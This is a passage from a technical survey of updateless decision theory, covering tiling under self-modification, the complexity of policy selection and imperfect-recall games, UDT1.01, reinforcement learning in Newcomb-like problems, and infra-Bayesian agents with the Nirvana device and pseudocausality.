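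In the first version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw. If those tosses imply a probability p of heads, paying is worth −10p + 100(1 − p), so the agent should pay when p is below 10/11. In the second version, the predictor gives the prize with a probability equal to the agent's probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses it might have seen. Paying after a particular series of tosses with probability w raises the chance of the prize by w. This increase is worth ½ × 100w = 50w in advance, and paying costs at most 10w, so the agent should pay no matter which tosses it saw. UDT1.1 gives the right answer in both versions, using the practice tosses exactly when the predictor does.

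Demski and colleagues would like an agent to treat its own computations in this way, but they do not know how to define the observations. An agent that thinks longer changes many beliefs at once, so its observation would have to be its whole list of prices. A sentence that describes the whole list is longer than any sentence the inductor prices at that stage. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished "Bayesian Logical Induction" assigns prices to these long sentences so that moving from one day's prices to the next counts as a Bayesian update. Today's price for φ must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices:

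P_today(φ) = Σ_Q P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q(φ)

This requirement is too weak by itself. An inductor could meet it by being certain that its prices will never change, in which case it would give any change probability zero.

### When an agent trusts its successors

A related question is whether an updateless agent would keep its decision rule if it could rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues define trust as not preferring to modify a later decision when given the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it. Earlier work on tiling concerned agents that had to prove that their successors would act well, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle to such proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues use this fact to prove results for UDT.

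One can describe a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond in certain ways to other observations. For every such action, there is another that looks the same but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to do so. A policy that modifies the agent therefore has an "effective" counterpart, which replaces the self-modifications with these lookalike actions and specifies the forced responses directly.

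For UDT1.1, the theorem assumes only that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. This is a form of fairness, since it rules out environments that reward the modification itself. Any self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as one that behaves the same way without self-modifying, so UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation and has no separate successor to trust. They want results that satisfy what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, which says that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. An agent needs this kind of trust if its successor is going to do new thinking.

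UDT1 is closer to this because it chooses each response separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, as the numbered copies did. Suppose an agent chooses a red or green button twice, knowing which turn it is on but not remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability r to choosing red on the other turn, red is worth 5r and green 10(1 − r), so it chooses red when r is above 2/3. Such an agent would want to rewrite itself to choose green on both turns. One can rule this out by assuming that whenever another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, UDT1 rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as the agent's own action. The theorem for UDT1 then follows, but, as Demski and colleagues admit, it follows almost entirely from this assumption.

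Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- A self-modification changes only one response, to a different observation, and cannot force a further modification.
- Its value equals that of the lookalike action, given that the agent already has the changed response.
- The agent expects the response that belongs to the best pair of actions to be worth at least as much as that pair, even if it does not know which response it is.
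- The agent is certain that the response UDT1 would choose separately is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT1.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best ordinary action. The second assumption implies that the modification is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and a response to the other observation. The next two assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least as well if UDT1 chooses the response to the other observation. By the last assumption, the agent already knows what UDT1 will choose, so this adds nothing to the value of the ordinary action. UDT1 therefore does not strictly prefer the modification to the best ordinary action.

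This covers an agent that knows its decision rule but not its future actions, as the Vingean principle requires. But the third assumption is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also allows the agent to be indifferent to modifying itself and excludes changes that affect many responses at once, such as installing a new decision rule.

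In all the theorems, every decision is evaluated by the same prior p, so they do not show that an agent would trust a successor that had improved its beliefs by thinking longer. Demski and Soto had earlier specified a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and colleagues say it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that further consistency requirements on the prices of long sentences would make a tiling theorem possible. One such requirement would be that an inductor that believes a general statement believes each instance to the same degree, including instances too long for its market to trade.

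## The cost of computing a policy, and cheaper approximations

UDT1.1 makes all its decisions in one calculation that compares every policy. Even for an agent that knows the consequences of each policy, this comparison quickly becomes too long to carry out as problems get larger. Faster methods restrict the environments the agent may face, or stop at a policy that no small change would improve.

### Counting policies

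Suppose an agent acts n times, choosing between two actions each time, and sees one of two observations after each action. It has one possible observation history before its first action, two before its second and four before its third. These add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 decision points. A policy picks one of two actions at each point, so there are 2^(2^n − 1) policies.

| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Nodes for backward induction |
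|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, about 2.1 billion | 341 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 | 349,525 |

The last column applies only to ordinary environments, where the agent can use backward induction, working back from its last decisions as AIXI does. The next observation depends on the agent's earlier actions, so the tree has to include those actions too, which gives four branches per step and (4^n − 1)/3 decision nodes. The calculation visits each node once, so its running time still grows exponentially with n, but a computer can easily handle ten steps.

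In a policy-dependent environment, an action can also affect histories that do not contain it, so the agent cannot choose its actions in one part of the decision tree without considering the rest.

*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of forum posts about making UDT computable, argues that no shortcut works in general. For any policy π, there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent that follows π exactly and a terrible outcome to every other agent. An agent that tests policies one by one in such an environment rules out only one policy with each failure. With five steps, it would need about a billion tests on average.

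The argument assumes that the agent can only test policies. If the environment's source code listed the rewarded policy, the agent could copy it. But most policy-dependent environments have no short description. Specifying an arbitrary one with five steps requires a probability for every combination of a decision point and a policy, which is 31 × 2^31, or about 67 billion, numbers. Diffractor points out that UDT1.1 assumes all this information is already in the prior.

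An agent that has to learn its environment faces a similar difficulty. Suppose it is learning which strings of n bits have some hidden property. If any set of strings might have the property, knowing the answers for some strings doesn't help the agent predict the rest, so it has to see almost all 2^n of them. If the property belongs to a sufficiently small class, the number of examples the agent needs grows only polynomially with n. Policy-dependent environments form an even larger class than arbitrary properties of strings, so no agent can learn to do well in all of them. Any guarantee for a practical version of UDT therefore has to be based on assumptions about the environment.

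### Games with imperfect recall

One possible restriction lets the environment consult the agent's policy only a few times. For example, a predictor might simulate the agent once before it acts. If the simulated agent and the real one receive the same observation, neither can tell which it is. The problem is then a single-player game with imperfect recall, like the absent-minded driver's, and its tree only has to show each occasion on which the agent runs. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give such simulations as one reason for studying these games.

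Decision points that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set. A strategy gives the probability of each action at each information set, and the expected utility is a polynomial in these probabilities, such as 4c − 3c² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues also show how to turn any polynomial in such probabilities into a game whose expected utility is that polynomial. Finding the best strategy can therefore be as hard as maximising an arbitrary polynomial.

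In 1992, Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo showed that an agent that never forgets anything can find its best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game. They also gave an early proof that the task can be NP-hard for an agent with imperfect recall. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem.

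Tewolde and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any strategy in a given game reaches a target expected utility, even when the game has only one information set and a tree three moves deep. The problem is also NP-hard when the agent never meets the same information set twice, even in trees four moves deep with two actions at each information set, so forgetting an earlier choice is enough to make it hard.

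The problem remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Suppose an algorithm could get within ε of the best value, as a fraction of the range of possible values, in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. Then every problem in NP would have a fast randomised algorithm that never gives a wrong answer, which few computer scientists expect.

An agent can instead look for a strategy that it has no reason to change at any single information set. In a CDT equilibrium, the agent has no reason to change its action on one visit to an information set if it follows its strategy on every other visit. In an EDT equilibrium, it has no reason to change its action probabilities at an information set if the change applies to every visit there. The CDT version uses the beliefs of a "thirder", who counts visits, and the EDT version uses those of a "halfer".

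An example from the 2023 paper shows how much these strategies can differ in value. At one information set, which it may meet twice, the agent goes left, centre or right with probabilities l, c and r. At another, it picks X or Y with probabilities x and y. Its expected utility is

U = 5lrx + ry

Always choosing centre, and X at the other set, is a CDT equilibrium worth 0. The agent can earn 5 only by going left on one visit and right on the other, so changing its action on only one visit gains nothing. This policy is not an EDT equilibrium, because going left or right with equal probability on each visit is worth 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25.

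Always choosing right and Y is an EDT equilibrium worth 1, because each action is best when the other is held fixed. To reach 1.25, the best value in this game, the agent has to change its behaviour at both information sets together. A UDT1 agent that treats its responses to other inputs as fixed would also be stuck at this equilibrium, whereas UDT1.1 would find the better strategy.

The best strategy is always an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is also a CDT equilibrium, so both kinds always exist. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, bring together the results on how hard each is to find. The cost depends on whether the allowed error may be exponentially small compared with the size of the game:

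| What the agent looks for | Exponentially small error | Error that shrinks only polynomially |
|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | NP-complete (deciding whether a target is reachable) | No polynomial-time method under standard assumptions |
| EDT equilibrium | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| CDT equilibrium | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of search problems in which repeated local improvements always lead to a solution, though perhaps only after exponentially many steps. PLS covers improvements in discrete steps, and CLS covers improvements in a continuous space. The complete problems of a class are the hardest in it, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for those of either class. The algorithms for EDT equilibria require a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. The proof that finding a CDT equilibrium belongs to CLS requires an easily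 calculated lower bound on how often the agent reaches any information set it can reach.

Looking for a local equilibrium is therefore easier, because one always exists and an agent that needs only moderate precision can find one in polynomial time. Finding a good equilibrium remains hard, since deciding whether there is an equilibrium of either kind that reaches a target utility is NP-hard.

CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum, meaning that no small shift in the probabilities raises expected utility in proportion to its size. An agent can therefore search for them by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises expected utility fastest. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared search algorithms on 61 problems, some of which involved testing agents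 in simulation. Regret matching consistently beat standard gradient methods, often by orders of magnitude. It makes an action more likely the more the agent would have gained by choosing it earlier. The comparison concerns strategies that meet the first-order conditions, which need not be optimal, since the strategy worth 0 in the example above also meets them.

### UDT1.01: restricting how histories influence each other

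Diffractor began the work on UDT1.01 to help Demski and Soto turn UDT into an algorithm. Like UDT1, it chooses one action at a time and aims for a locally good policy instead of the best one. It starts from a restriction called local affineness, under which the rest of the policy does not change how an action in one history affects what happens in another.

With two actions and two observations, both labelled 0 and 1, let π(g) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 in history g. The environment is locally affine if the probability of observing 1 after any history h has the form

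P(1 | h, π) = c_h + Σ_g m_h(g) · π(g)

The formula sums over all the agent's decision points and never multiplies action probabilities from different histories. The number m_h(g) measures the influence of g on h. If it is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 in g raises the probability of observing 1 after h by three percentage points. In the game with the coloured lights, pressing on red has an influence of 1 on whether the agent receives the bonus on green. Diffractor calls the absolute value of m_h(g) the influence measure.

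A designer can describe such an environment with one number for each pair of decision points and one constant for each decision point. The total grows exponentially with the number of steps, rather than doubly exponentially as it does for an arbitrary environment. Five steps require 31 × 32 = 992 numbers, compared with 67 billion for an arbitrary environment, and ten steps require about a million.

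Influence measures also help explain when an updateless agent will remain bound by its bad early decisions. P(1 | h, π) is largest when the agent takes action 1 wherever m_h(g) is positive and action 0 elsewhere, and smallest when it does the opposite. The difference between these two values is the sum of the absolute values of all the influences on h, which cannot exceed 1 because both values are probabilities.

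An environment that rewards only one policy breaks this limit. An affine formula can approximate it near the rewarded policy, but a departure at any of the 31 decision points then lowers the probability of the reward from 1 to 0, so the influences add up to 31. For policies further away, the formula gives negative probabilities. An agent that believed it was in such an environment would follow the prescribed policy forever, because it would always think that its present action determined what had happened at the start.

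Even when the total influence is limited, an early plan can override later evidence. Let μ(g) be the prior probability of reaching the history g, and suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1. The agent's action in g can then change its expected utility in two ways. The consequences after g can change it by at most about μ(g), and the action's effect on the first observation can change it by at most about the influence of g on that observation. If g has probability 0.1 and influence 0.02, the consequences after g will usually decide what the agent does. But long histories have small prior probabilities, so even a small influence on the first observation may eventually matter more. Diffractor wants an agent for which the average ratio of influence to probability approaches zero as a history gets longer. Such an agent would defer to any particular early version of itself less and less often.

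Local affineness does not make the best policy easy to find, because expected utility can still contain products of action probabilities. In Diffractor's "surprise game", an agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 otherwise, and the monster is prepared with the same probability p with which the agent fights:

EU = 0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

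The best value is p = ¼, which is worth 0.5625. The slope of this expression is 0.5 − 2p, so a slightly higher chance of fighting raises the value when p is below ¼ and lowers it when p is above. Diffractor proposes an agent that estimates its own p and calculates the slope, then fights if its estimate is below ¼ and plays safe otherwise. If it learns to predict itself well, its estimate should settle around ¼, and it should fight about a quarter of the time without tossing a coin.

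Diffractor expects such methods to find good policies because gradient methods work well in other problems with many dimensions, such as training neural networks. This analogy doesn't guarantee good policies, and the first-order conditions can also hold at a poor strategy, such as the one worth 0 in the game with imperfect recall.

### Observations the agent did not plan for

The agent also needs computation to estimate the influences and expected utilities. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can list its responses in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it cannot or did not. The colour of a light is plannable. An estimate that a certain policy is worth 0.7 is usually unplanned, because the agent learns it while working out what to plan. Adding such estimates to the list makes it longer, and choosing the new responses requires further estimates that are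 not on it.

Responding to unplanned observations can be valuable. Suppose one of two actions yields 10 and the other yields nothing, each is equally likely to be the better one, and a calculation will show which is better. Choosing before the calculation has an expected value of 5, compared with 10 for choosing after it. Waiting can be worse if another player can see and react to the agent's current commitments but cannot predict the agent's later decisions, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong.

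UDT1.01 therefore lets the agent use its latest calculations, while earlier beliefs still govern some of the effects of its action. Its decision rule adds up four groups of terms:

- **Causal effects** are the action's effects on the agent's future. The agent estimates them with its current beliefs.
- **Retrocausal effects** are effects on the agent's past through a prediction, as in Parfit's hitchhiker. The agent estimates them with the beliefs it had just before it saw the result of the prediction.
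- **Acausal effects** are effects on branches the agent is not in, as in counterfactual mugging. The agent estimates them with the beliefs it had when it last did not know which branch would occur.
- **Corrections for expected mistakes** apply when the agent earlier thought that its later self would misjudge an action. An early commitment can have effects of its own that a later calculation would leave out.

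Demski's policy selection uses a single early stage of reasoning to choose the whole policy, whereas UDT1.01 picks a different stage for each effect. UDT1.01 adds the terms for these effects together, so an earlier plan does not bind the agent absolutely. If the causal effects turn out much larger than the agent expected when it made the plan, they can outweigh the other terms.

The agent can save more work by estimating only how an action affects its overall expected utility, instead of tracing the effect through every history. It then needs roughly one number for each future history instead of one for each pair of histories. For ten steps, that is about a thousand numbers instead of a million. Infra-Bayesian learning uses a similar summary for branches the agent is not in. Grouping similar histories could make the amount of computation polynomial, but Diffractor knew of no principled way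 to choose the groups.

Diffractor considers agents that respond to each plannable observation by choosing an algorithm to run on their unplanned information. Diffractor reports a proof that using UDT1.01 slightly more often helps any such agent at least as much as using any other algorithm slightly more often. The result covers only small changes, and Diffractor calls its assumptions "concerningly strong". Diffractor also could not make UDT1.01 work with a logical inductor as its source of beliefs.

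The series is planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth. As of December 2025, its index listed only five. These explain the ideas behind the rule but don't give the algorithm. The fifth covers how a logical inductor could represent beliefs about exponentially many possibilities without listing them.

### Learning the value of actions

Many reinforcement learning agents don't plan over policies. A value-based agent keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state, called a Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when the rewards and the next state may depend on the agent's policy.

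One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better. But if the car always drives carefully and other drivers find out, they may cut in front of it more often, an effect that the daily experiment doesn't measure.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's probability p of taking one box. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and is otherwise empty, and the transparent box contains 5:

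Value of taking one box = 10p

Value of taking both boxes = 10p + 5

Expected reward of the policy = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy is p = 1, which earns 10. At every p, however, the agent finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it moves towards p = 0 and earns 5. If the predictor forecast the actual choice with fixed accuracy, even when the agent was exploring, the problem would be an ordinary environment, and a value-based agent could learn to take one box.

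Bell and colleagues prove that if the agent's policy converges, its limit must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under that policy has the highest value given that the agent follows it. The proof assumes that the agent eventually stops taking actions with lower Q-values and that its Q-values become accurate if its policy converges. If some other action were better, its Q-value would eventually be higher and the policy would change. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if the agent keeps exploring, its learning rates are suitable, and its environment responds continuously to its policy.

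Every environment of this continuous kind has a ratifiable policy, but that policy need not be good. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In another game, an agent meets an opponent with the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both ratifiable, so the agent may settle on B and get half of what it could.

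If the agent stops exploring, the limit only has to satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions the policy takes have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as always one-boxing, satisfies this. An agent could therefore settle on one-boxing if it stopped trying the alternative early enough, but nothing in the learning method guides it there.

The agent may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which city the agent will choose, Damascus or Aleppo, and goes there. The agent earns 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability ½, which gives an expected reward of 5. An agent that takes its highest-rated action except for a small probability ε of exploring can never mix evenly, so its policy cannot converge. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward is only 20 × 0.01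 × 0.99, or about 0.2.

A softmax agent is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values and gradually becomes less random, so it can approach an even mixture. Bell and colleagues tested such agents on a version of the Death in Damascus problem in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. The best policy in this version is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The agents reliably learned this mixture if their randomness declined slowly enough, in tests with at least 20,000 runs for each rate of decline.

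Slow learning does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy chooses each with equal probability, but an agent close to this policy tends to move away from it. They proved that a softmax agent's policy almost surely never converges in this problem. They also tested a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. Neither kind of agent appeared to settle in five runs each. The agents with a fixed exploration rate switched between actions in longer and longer cycles, so even the share of time spent on each action did not seem to converge. Bell and colleagues could not prove that convergence is impossible in this game.

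These failures occur because the Q-values leave out the policy's effect on the forecast. In the Newcomb example, a small increase in p raises the expected reward by 5 times as much, although one-boxing always has the lower Q-value. Modelling the predictor's simulation as another visit by the agent would include this effect. The agent could then take one box for the same reason as Cooper and colleagues' agents that suspect they are simulations. This is why the CDT equilibria of games with imperfect recall can agree with the slope of expected utility, while the Q-values here do not.

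A learner can also assign values directly to policies. Earlier studies that Bell and colleagues cite found that such a learner converges to the best policy among those it considers. Trying every policy is practical only for a short list, since even five binary decisions in a row allow about two billion policies. Some researchers have instead trained a function to predict expected reward from a description of the policy, so that experience with one policy helps predict the reward of others. In principle this avoids the problem with Q-values, but those researchers had not tested it in Newcomb-like environments, and Bell and colleagues left open how practical it would be.

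## Infra-Bayesian agents: learning when the environment depends on the policy

A value-based learner takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem because its estimates leave out the effect of its policy on the predictor's forecast. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning that can include this effect. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (Diffractor), who later wrote the UDT1.01 series, presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses can be sets of probability distributions instead of single distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the worst distribution in the set.

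### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Kosoy and Appel began with environments too complex for an agent to model exactly. A Bayesian agent must compute with its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself. But the world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are more complex, so none of these hypotheses is exactly true, and the agent's prior lacks a "grain of truth". In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), Brittany Gelb adds that no prior can treat all environments as possible, let alone equally possible.

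Suppose the world consists of two bits, both equal to 1, and the agent's prior allows every combination except this one. When the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. Further thought won't correct the mistake, because Bayesian updating never raises a probability of zero.

A set of distributions can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others follow no pattern the agent could compute. The agent can use the set of all distributions under which every second bit is certain to be 0. A Bayesian agent would have to average over this set, which would give it a definite probability for each of the other bits, and these would probably be wrong.

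The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of a set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. If H is the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, the agent chooses

π* = argmax_π min_{e ∈ H} E[U | π, e]

Kosoy and Appel imagine an adversary called Murphy, who sees the policy and then picks the worst environment in H. An agent with several hypotheses H_1, H_2, … gives them prior weights w_i and maximises

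V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min_{e ∈ H_i} E[U | π, e]

The agent therefore assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses, which limits its pessimism. A commenter on the introduction imagined an agent choosing between slot machines while a meteor might be about to kill it. Suppose the agent assigns 95% probability to the machines working normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything could happen. If the worst case under the second hypothesis is the same for every policy, that hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. If some actions would still have value before the meteor struck, such as saying goodbye to family, the hypothesis has a small influence. But an agent with Knightian uncertainty about the meteor itself might spend all its time saying goodbye.

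### Updating without abandoning the plan

Worst-case planning can conflict with ordinary updating. Kosoy and Appel illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees the coin land and says "heads" or "tails", but it has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, but on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Saying "tails" on tails is never worse, which leaves two policies to compare:

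| Policy | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to always say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent updates each environment separately, either answer earns 0 in the worst case, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

Kosoy and Appel repair this by keeping a record of the utility that the agent's policy would have earned in the branches it has ruled out. The value of an action in each environment then has the form

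λ · E_μ[U] + b

where λ is the prior probability of what the agent has seen, μ is the distribution over what happens next, and b is the contribution of the other branches. After heads, λ is ½ in both environments, and b is 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads:

Say "heads": min(½ · 1 + 0.5, ½ · 0 + 0.25) = 0.25

Say "tails": min(½ · 0 + 0.5, ½ · 1 + 0.25) = 0.5

These are the values from the original plan. In *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* (2020), Appel and Kosoy prove that their update rule is dynamically consistent in general, so an agent that updates on what it sees never comes to prefer a different plan. To apply the rule, the agent needs to know its utility function and what it would have done in the other branches.

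### The Nirvana device

The environments in these sets respond only to the agent's actions. Kosoy and Appel represent a predictor by including one environment for each forecast it could make. Given a policy-dependent environment e(π, h), they fix the first argument at a policy π′ to get an environment in which the predictor has forecast π′. The hypothesis is the set of these environments for all π′.

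They then add a rule. If the agent ever takes an action that π′ would not have taken, the history ends in a special observation called Nirvana, which is worth infinite utility. An environment in which the agent would reach Nirvana can't be its worst case. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor then looks like this:

| | Forecast of one box | Forecast of both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
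| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box because of the added rule. Without it, the two Nirvana entries would be $0 and $1,001,000, and the worst cases would be $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Pessimism alone would therefore lead the agent to take both boxes.

If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, its errors are part of the randomness in each environment. The worst cases become $990,000 and $11,000, as in the calculation for EDT.

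Kosoy argues that believing in Nirvana is harmless because the agent never sees a false forecast, so its experience never contradicts the hypothesis. The device depends on the agent planning for the worst case. One defender noted that an agent planning for the best case would need the opposite rule, under which false forecasts lead to hell.

Combined with the update rule, the device also makes the agent pay in counterfactual mugging. When the agent starts with $100 and the coin has landed heads, the tails branch contributes b = ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 if the predictor has forecast payment, and b = ½ × 100 = 50 if it has forecast refusal. Paying leads to Nirvana if the predictor has forecast refusal, so the worst case for paying is ½ × 0 + 5,050 = $5,050. Refusing leads to Nirvana if the predictor has forecast payment, so the worst case for refusing is ½ × 100 + 50 = $100. The agent therefore pays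 after seeing heads, and the two values are the ones UDT1.1 calculates in advance.

*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* contains a general result that Appel and Kosoy call "Maximin UDT". For a set of policy-dependent environments, the agent picks the policy with the best worst case over the set. If the set has only one member, the agent chooses exactly as UDT does. The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect on the environment now. It also assumes that the agent remembers its past, so it doesn't cover the absent-minded driver.

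Appel and Kosoy call this kind of analysis "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the correct hypothesis at the start. They are more interested in whether an agent that faces a problem repeatedly can learn to solve it.

### Contradictions as missing probability

Infinite utility is awkward to calculate with, and Kosoy says she first introduced it as an ad hoc idea. A later formulation, in the series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, treats a false forecast as a contradiction and removes its probability. The agent tries to minimise a loss L, which measures outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1.

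A contribution θ on a finite set X gives each element a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers sum to at most one:

Σ_x θ(x) ≤ 1

If the total is below one, the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. A supracontribution Θ is a closed, convex set of contributions that includes zero, and also includes every contribution smaller than one of its members. The expected loss is the worst over the set:

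E_Θ[L] = max_{θ ∈ Θ} Σ_x θ(x) · L(x)

The formulation is called "fuzzy" because a distribution can belong to Θ to a degree. For example, a distribution belongs to degree 0.7 if 0.7 is the largest number it can be multiplied by to give a member of Θ.

A law assigns each policy a supracontribution over the complete histories that could result from following it. The series defines laws for Newcomb-like problems using supra-POMDPs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model in which an agent's actions change a state that the agent can only partly observe. In a supra-POMDP, each combination of state and action leads to a supracontribution over next states instead of a single probability distribution.

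For a Newcomb-like problem, the state consists of the forecast policy and the observations so far. The model works in episodes:

1. At the start of an episode, the forecast could be any policy.
2. If the agent's action matches the forecast policy, the problem's own probabilities determine the next observation.
3. If the action does not match, the next supracontribution contains only zero, so that branch disappears.
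4. When the episode ends, the forecast is open again.

A branch that disappears adds no loss, so an adversary gains nothing by making a forecast that the agent will contradict. In XOR blackmail, this removes only part of the probability. Use the earlier amounts, with a 1% chance of termites, and let a loss of 1 stand for $10,000:

| Policy | Loss if the forecast is "pay" | Loss if the forecast is "refuse" | Worst case |
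|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.0199 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 | 0.01 |

When an agent that would refuse faces a forecast of "pay", the letter arrives with probability 0.99. The agent then contradicts the forecast, so this 0.99 drops out of the calculation and only the 1% chance of termites without a letter remains. The worst cases correspond to $199 and $100, as in the original table, so the agent refuses.

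### Which forecasts the agent can test

A false forecast leads to a contradiction only if the agent reaches a situation in which it acts differently from the forecast. With transparent boxes, it may never reach one. Suppose a perfect predictor fills the large box only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the $1,000. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if the large box is full and take it if the large box is empty. If the predictor wrongly forecasts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the large one full, it leaves the large box empty, the agent takes the $1,000, and nothing contradicts the forecast. The worst case of the best policy is therefore $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies and expects the large box to be empty either way.

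The condition that rules this out is called pseudocausality. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that every worse policy has some chance of leading to a history in which it acts differently from π*. Formally, a policy π is also optimal whenever every history that π can produce is consistent with π*. Always taking both boxes violates this condition, because it is worse than the optimal policy but leads only to an empty box, where the optimal policy takes the $1,000 too.

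| Problem | Pseudocausal? |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes |
| XOR blackmail | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, large box empty only if the agent would take both on seeing it empty | Yes |
| Transparent boxes, large box full only if the agent would take one on seeing it full, perfect predictor | No |
| The same problem with a predictor that sometimes fills the box by mistake | Yes |

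The two transparent problems with perfect predictors differ because the agent gives up $1,000 in different situations. In the first, its policy is to give up the money if it sees an empty box, and when this is forecast correctly, it never sees one. A wrong forecast would show it an empty box, and it could then prove the forecast false. In the second, it gives up the money if it sees a full box. A wrong forecast keeps the box empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove it false. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the second problem, so a driver whose predictions were never wrong would cause the same difficulty.

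Noise removes the difficulty, but only gradually in the fuzzy version. Suppose the predictor fills the box by mistake with probability ε when it forecasts that the agent would take both. If it makes this forecast about an agent with the best policy, the agent contradicts it with probability ε in each episode. After n episodes with the same wrong forecast, only (1 − ε)^n of the probability remains, which at ε = 0.01 is 37% after 100 episodes and 0.7% after 500. If a contradiction instead has infinite utility, any chance of one rules out the wrong forecast from the first episode.

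Kosoy mentions two other repairs, neither of which fully satisfies her. One gives impossible situations an infinitesimal probability, which complicates the mathematics. In the other, the agent sometimes acts at random, and under its hypothesis the predictor forecasts the intended action before the random disturbance occurs. Learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, but she sees no deeper justification for using it here.

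She also suggests accepting pseudocausality as a standard of fairness, under which an environment may not punish an agent for what it would do in a situation of probability zero. This is narrower than Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, under which the transparent problem with a perfect predictor is fair. The restriction excludes few realistic problems, since real predictors make mistakes. But if these are very rare, an agent using the fuzzy version may need very many episodes before the mistakes help it.

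### What repetition guarantees

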